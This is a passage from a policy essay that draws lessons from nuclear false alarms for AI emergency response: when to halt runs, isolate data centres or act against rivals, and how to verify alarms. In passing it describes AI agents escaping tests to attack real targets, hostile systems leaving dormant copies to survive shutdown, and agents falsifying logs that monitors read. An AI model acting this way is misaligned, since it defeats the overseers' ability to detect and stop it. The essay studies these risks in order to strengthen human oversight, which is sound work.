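Missile timings are fixed while AI timings are uncertain, which weakens any direct comparison of response times. But planners who don't know their deadline may assume the shortest one they can imagine, and then build procedures as hurried as the nuclear procedures of 1979 for an emergency that would have allowed a week.

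Developers can also halt a run, which stops the agents from acting while people read the logs. A president has no comparable way to stop incoming warheads for an hour while officers examine the radar data. The objection that humans are too slow is correct in some cases, but it mainly supports automating the halt. Once the halt has worked, people have time to decide about anything more drastic.

Around 1960, General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, wanted a missile force that could react within two to five minutes of a warning. Gerard Smith, the State Department's head of policy planning, asked why a force that was supposed to survive an attack needed "instant reaction", according to the National Security Archive. The AI equivalent of a survivable force is a society that can withstand both the emergency and the response to it. Gruetzemacher recommends hardening food, medicine and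 power supplies so that an emergency shutdown would do less damage. He expects this to make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, but it would also make them more likely to order one by mistake.

### Four responses compared

The earlier rule says to act when the chance that an alarm is true exceeds C_F / (C_F + C_M), where C_F is the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_M is the added loss from not acting on a true one. A hair trigger raises a narrower question, which is whether to act now or check first. Suppose a reliable check is available, and waiting for it would forfeit a fraction w of what prompt action could save. Waiting then risks only w × C_M, so it is better to act before the check only if

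p > C_F / (C_F + w × C_M)

The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works. One unit is the loss from halting one training run for no reason. C_M is the loss the response would prevent minus the loss it would cause, because an attacked country may retaliate whether or not the alarm was true.

| Response | C_F | C_M | Length of check, and share lost by waiting | Threshold if no check is possible | Threshold for acting before the check | The same, if C_M is 100 times larger |
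|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting one's own run | 1 | 100 | An hour, 50% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Isolating a data centre | 100 | 2,000 | An hour, 20% | 5% | 20% | 0.25% |
| Covert sabotage abroad | 10,000 | 20,000 | A week, 5% | 33% | 91% | 9% |
| Armed strike | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | A week, 2% | 80% | 99.5% | 67% |

Halting a run is worthwhile even on a very weak alarm. The objection that a pause is reversible, and so automatic action may be right, holds fully here. The argument against hair triggers should not cover such halts, because its third premise is false for them.

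Isolating a data centre is harder to judge because much depends on who uses it. If it only trains models, cutting it off is much like halting a training run. If hospitals and payment systems rely on it, taking an hour to check the alarm first could be worth the risk. Gruetzemacher puts measures that affect no more than one facility in the mildest of his three classes. He expects the next class to be much larger in scale, because an AI that a single shutdown could not contain would probably have spread to far more than two or three data centres.

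Covert sabotage and armed strikes require near certainty if the attacker could have waited for a check. Striking quickly gains little, since nobody can move a data centre in a week. If the rival has already copied the finished model elsewhere, destroying the building saves very little. C_M may then fall below zero, in which case no amount of evidence would justify the strike.

### If missing the emergency would be far worse

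The last column of the table addresses the objection that a missed emergency could do far more harm than a false alarm. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, which is a reason to use large numbers for that harm. If the loss from a missed emergency is a hundred times larger, the threshold for sabotage without a check falls from 91 percent to 9 percent.

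This objection has force, because someone who believes the stakes are that high cannot reasonably demand near-certainty before acting. But they still need to know whether the probability that an alarm is real reaches 9 percent.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a rival is about to lose control of a dangerous AI, and that intelligence agencies would notice nine times out of ten but also produce two false reports a year. A single report then has about a 0.4 percent chance of being true. If a second source is ten times as likely to agree with a true report as with a false one, its agreement raises the chance to about 4 percent, which is still too low to act on. For someone who starts from a yearly chance of 20 percent, the chance is about 8 percent after the first report and 47 percent after the second source agrees. The second source would change that person's decision, so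 the check is worth having even when the stakes are very high.

High stakes may also raise C_F. A government that thinks the AI race will decide its survival is likely to retaliate harder when someone sabotages its project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes escalation, possibly to nuclear war, as a substantial drawback of using threats to deter AI development, though it accepts that an unrestrained race would raise this risk too.

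Supporters of sabotage as a deterrent could object that a promise to confirm an alarm before acting would weaken the threat. American planners had the same worry about ruling out launch on warning and preferred to leave Moscow uncertain. But a rival that expects sabotage in a week has almost as much reason to hold back as one that expects it within the hour, so the promise should weaken the threat only slightly. Barnett and Scher write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work. A government with that much information would seldom need to act on an unconfirmed alarm.

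Armed strikes are the one response for which leaders have apparently endorsed a human check. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. It also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who agrees with the principle but warns that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. The agreement also might not cover a covert cyberattack, which might not count as a major military operation.

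### When people are too slow, or would rather not look

Gruetzemacher matches the response to the type of emergency. For accidents, such as runaway competition between agents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers that operators can quickly reset. For an AI that deliberately resists control, he wants people with proper authority to order each step and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

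The distinction is sensible, but responders would need to know which type of emergency they faced. In July, Hugging Face did not know whose agents it was fighting, and OpenAI's staff did not understand what their own agents' message board was for. Gruetzemacher calls detection and verification crucial but leaves both outside his framework. His mildest measures for the two types do overlap, however. Isolating the affected machines is right in either case, so responders can do it before they know what the agents are.

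He is much more cautious about automating the most extreme responses, which shut down power and other infrastructure across whole countries. He writes that circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable there because of the damage a false positive would cause. He wants these shutdowns to require very high confidence and approval from the highest political authority, but concedes that such confidence may be hard to get quickly. He makes an exception for an emergency that has already damaged people's ability to respond, and suggests that operators who cannot reach anyone in charge might need a protocol that defaults to shutdown.

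That proposal resembles Perimeter, the Soviet back-up system in case the leadership was cut off. Both address a real problem, since an AI that had cut off the people in charge would also have cut off any human check. But communications fail for ordinary reasons far more often than AIs seize control. Besides lost communications, Perimeter checked for signs such as nuclear explosions. A default shutdown should likewise require, at a minimum, evidence of the emergency that a broken cable could not produce. Even then, the evidence might never reach the right people, and nobody has a good solution to that problem.

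Commercial pressure is a more immediate problem, and the nuclear record is of little help with it because NORAD's duty officers had no commercial stake in their decisions. A company that halts a run loses money and perhaps falls behind a competitor. It can justify carrying on by saying that most alarms are false, which can be true and still be convenient for a busy team to believe. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's staff ignored the June warning for commercial reasons. They seem to have expected hacking in a hacking test, but outsiders would find it hard to tell which explanation was right.

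This objection supports automatic halts, which have no counterpart in the missile case. If a training run stops unless someone can show the alarm is false, staff can't keep it going by explaining the alarm away in the moment. They may still be tempted to restart early, so someone with no stake in the training schedule should decide when the run resumes.

### What the nuclear repairs suggest

The rule of taking recallable steps first transfers best inside a company, where staff can freeze an agent's access keys, copy its logs and halt its run within minutes. Bomber crews could likewise start their engines on a weak alarm, because shutting them down again restored the earlier situation. Reversing a shutdown is riskier with an AI, since restarting it may bring back the danger. Gruetzemacher points out that a hostile system could leave dormant copies of itself on other devices and wait for people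 to relax. He suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis. Between governments, the recallable step is usually to ask a question, because preparing a cyberattack as a precaution could look like the start of one.

For AI developers, the rule that tests should be kept off live systems must also protect outsiders, because an agent in a test may get out and attack real targets. Physical separation is still the right remedy, and delays in providing it are often due to priorities. Hart and Goldwater found that, after the false alarm, officials approved NORAD's separate test centre in under two months, when such approvals normally took 12 to 18 months. Unlike that centre, a facility for testing AI agents has to contain software that may search every connection for a weakness. Removing all outside connections may make the test less realistic.

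**Routine messages should not resemble alarms.** Tests on a warning line should be impossible to mistake for an attack, and alert software should keep drills separate from live messages. Both rules apply directly to AI emergencies. AI developers also have to guard against the opposite mistake, in which a real alarm looks routine because tests produce similar alerts all day. They could give every authorised test action a mark that monitoring software can verify and the agent cannot forge. An attack without the mark, or outside the permitted targets, would then stand out.

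The nuclear rule of requiring independent evidence transfers well to AI in principle but is hard to apply. Infrared satellites and radars rely on different physics, but two AI monitors may come from the same model and share its blind spots. Both may also read logs that the agents have falsified. Better sources include reports from victims and network records on machines the agents cannot reach. Evidence about foreign projects is thinner still, for the reasons Arnold gives in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, and two agencies may agree only because they read the same intercepted message.

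Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the assessment of an alarm from the response to it, because the two jobs involve different considerations. AI companies have a further reason to do this, because the people who assess an alarm may want their experiment to finish. But not every decision needs a second team. Anyone on duty should be able to halt a run at once, while restarting it should require outside approval. The rule applies in full to sabotage, and an agency that proposes an operation should not also certify the evidence for it.

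The senators also thought a checklist would be very useful to officers in a real attack, but doubted that anyone could write one for every situation. The same limit applies to AI emergencies, which vary more than missile attacks. A short list for the first hour, covering how to stop the agents, preserve the evidence and notify possible victims, is more likely to fit an unforeseen event than a long plan that assumes a particular kind of AI.

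**Notifications should reach the people watching the screens.** In 1995 Norway's letter reached Moscow but not the radar crews. A US–China incident line could fail in the same way if messages stop at a foreign ministry. Bessent expected the two governments to set up the line and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Paul Triolo told VOA that the line would probably need its own technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

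These suggestions are compatible if the message goes to leaders and technicians at the same time. A leader who hears of an incident before any technician has examined it is in roughly the position Boris Yeltsin may have been in, looking at a track on a screen with nobody to explain it. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge Washington and Beijing to talk regularly before they need to. This would also show whether messages reach the right people. Neither government could safely wait until an emergency to find that out.
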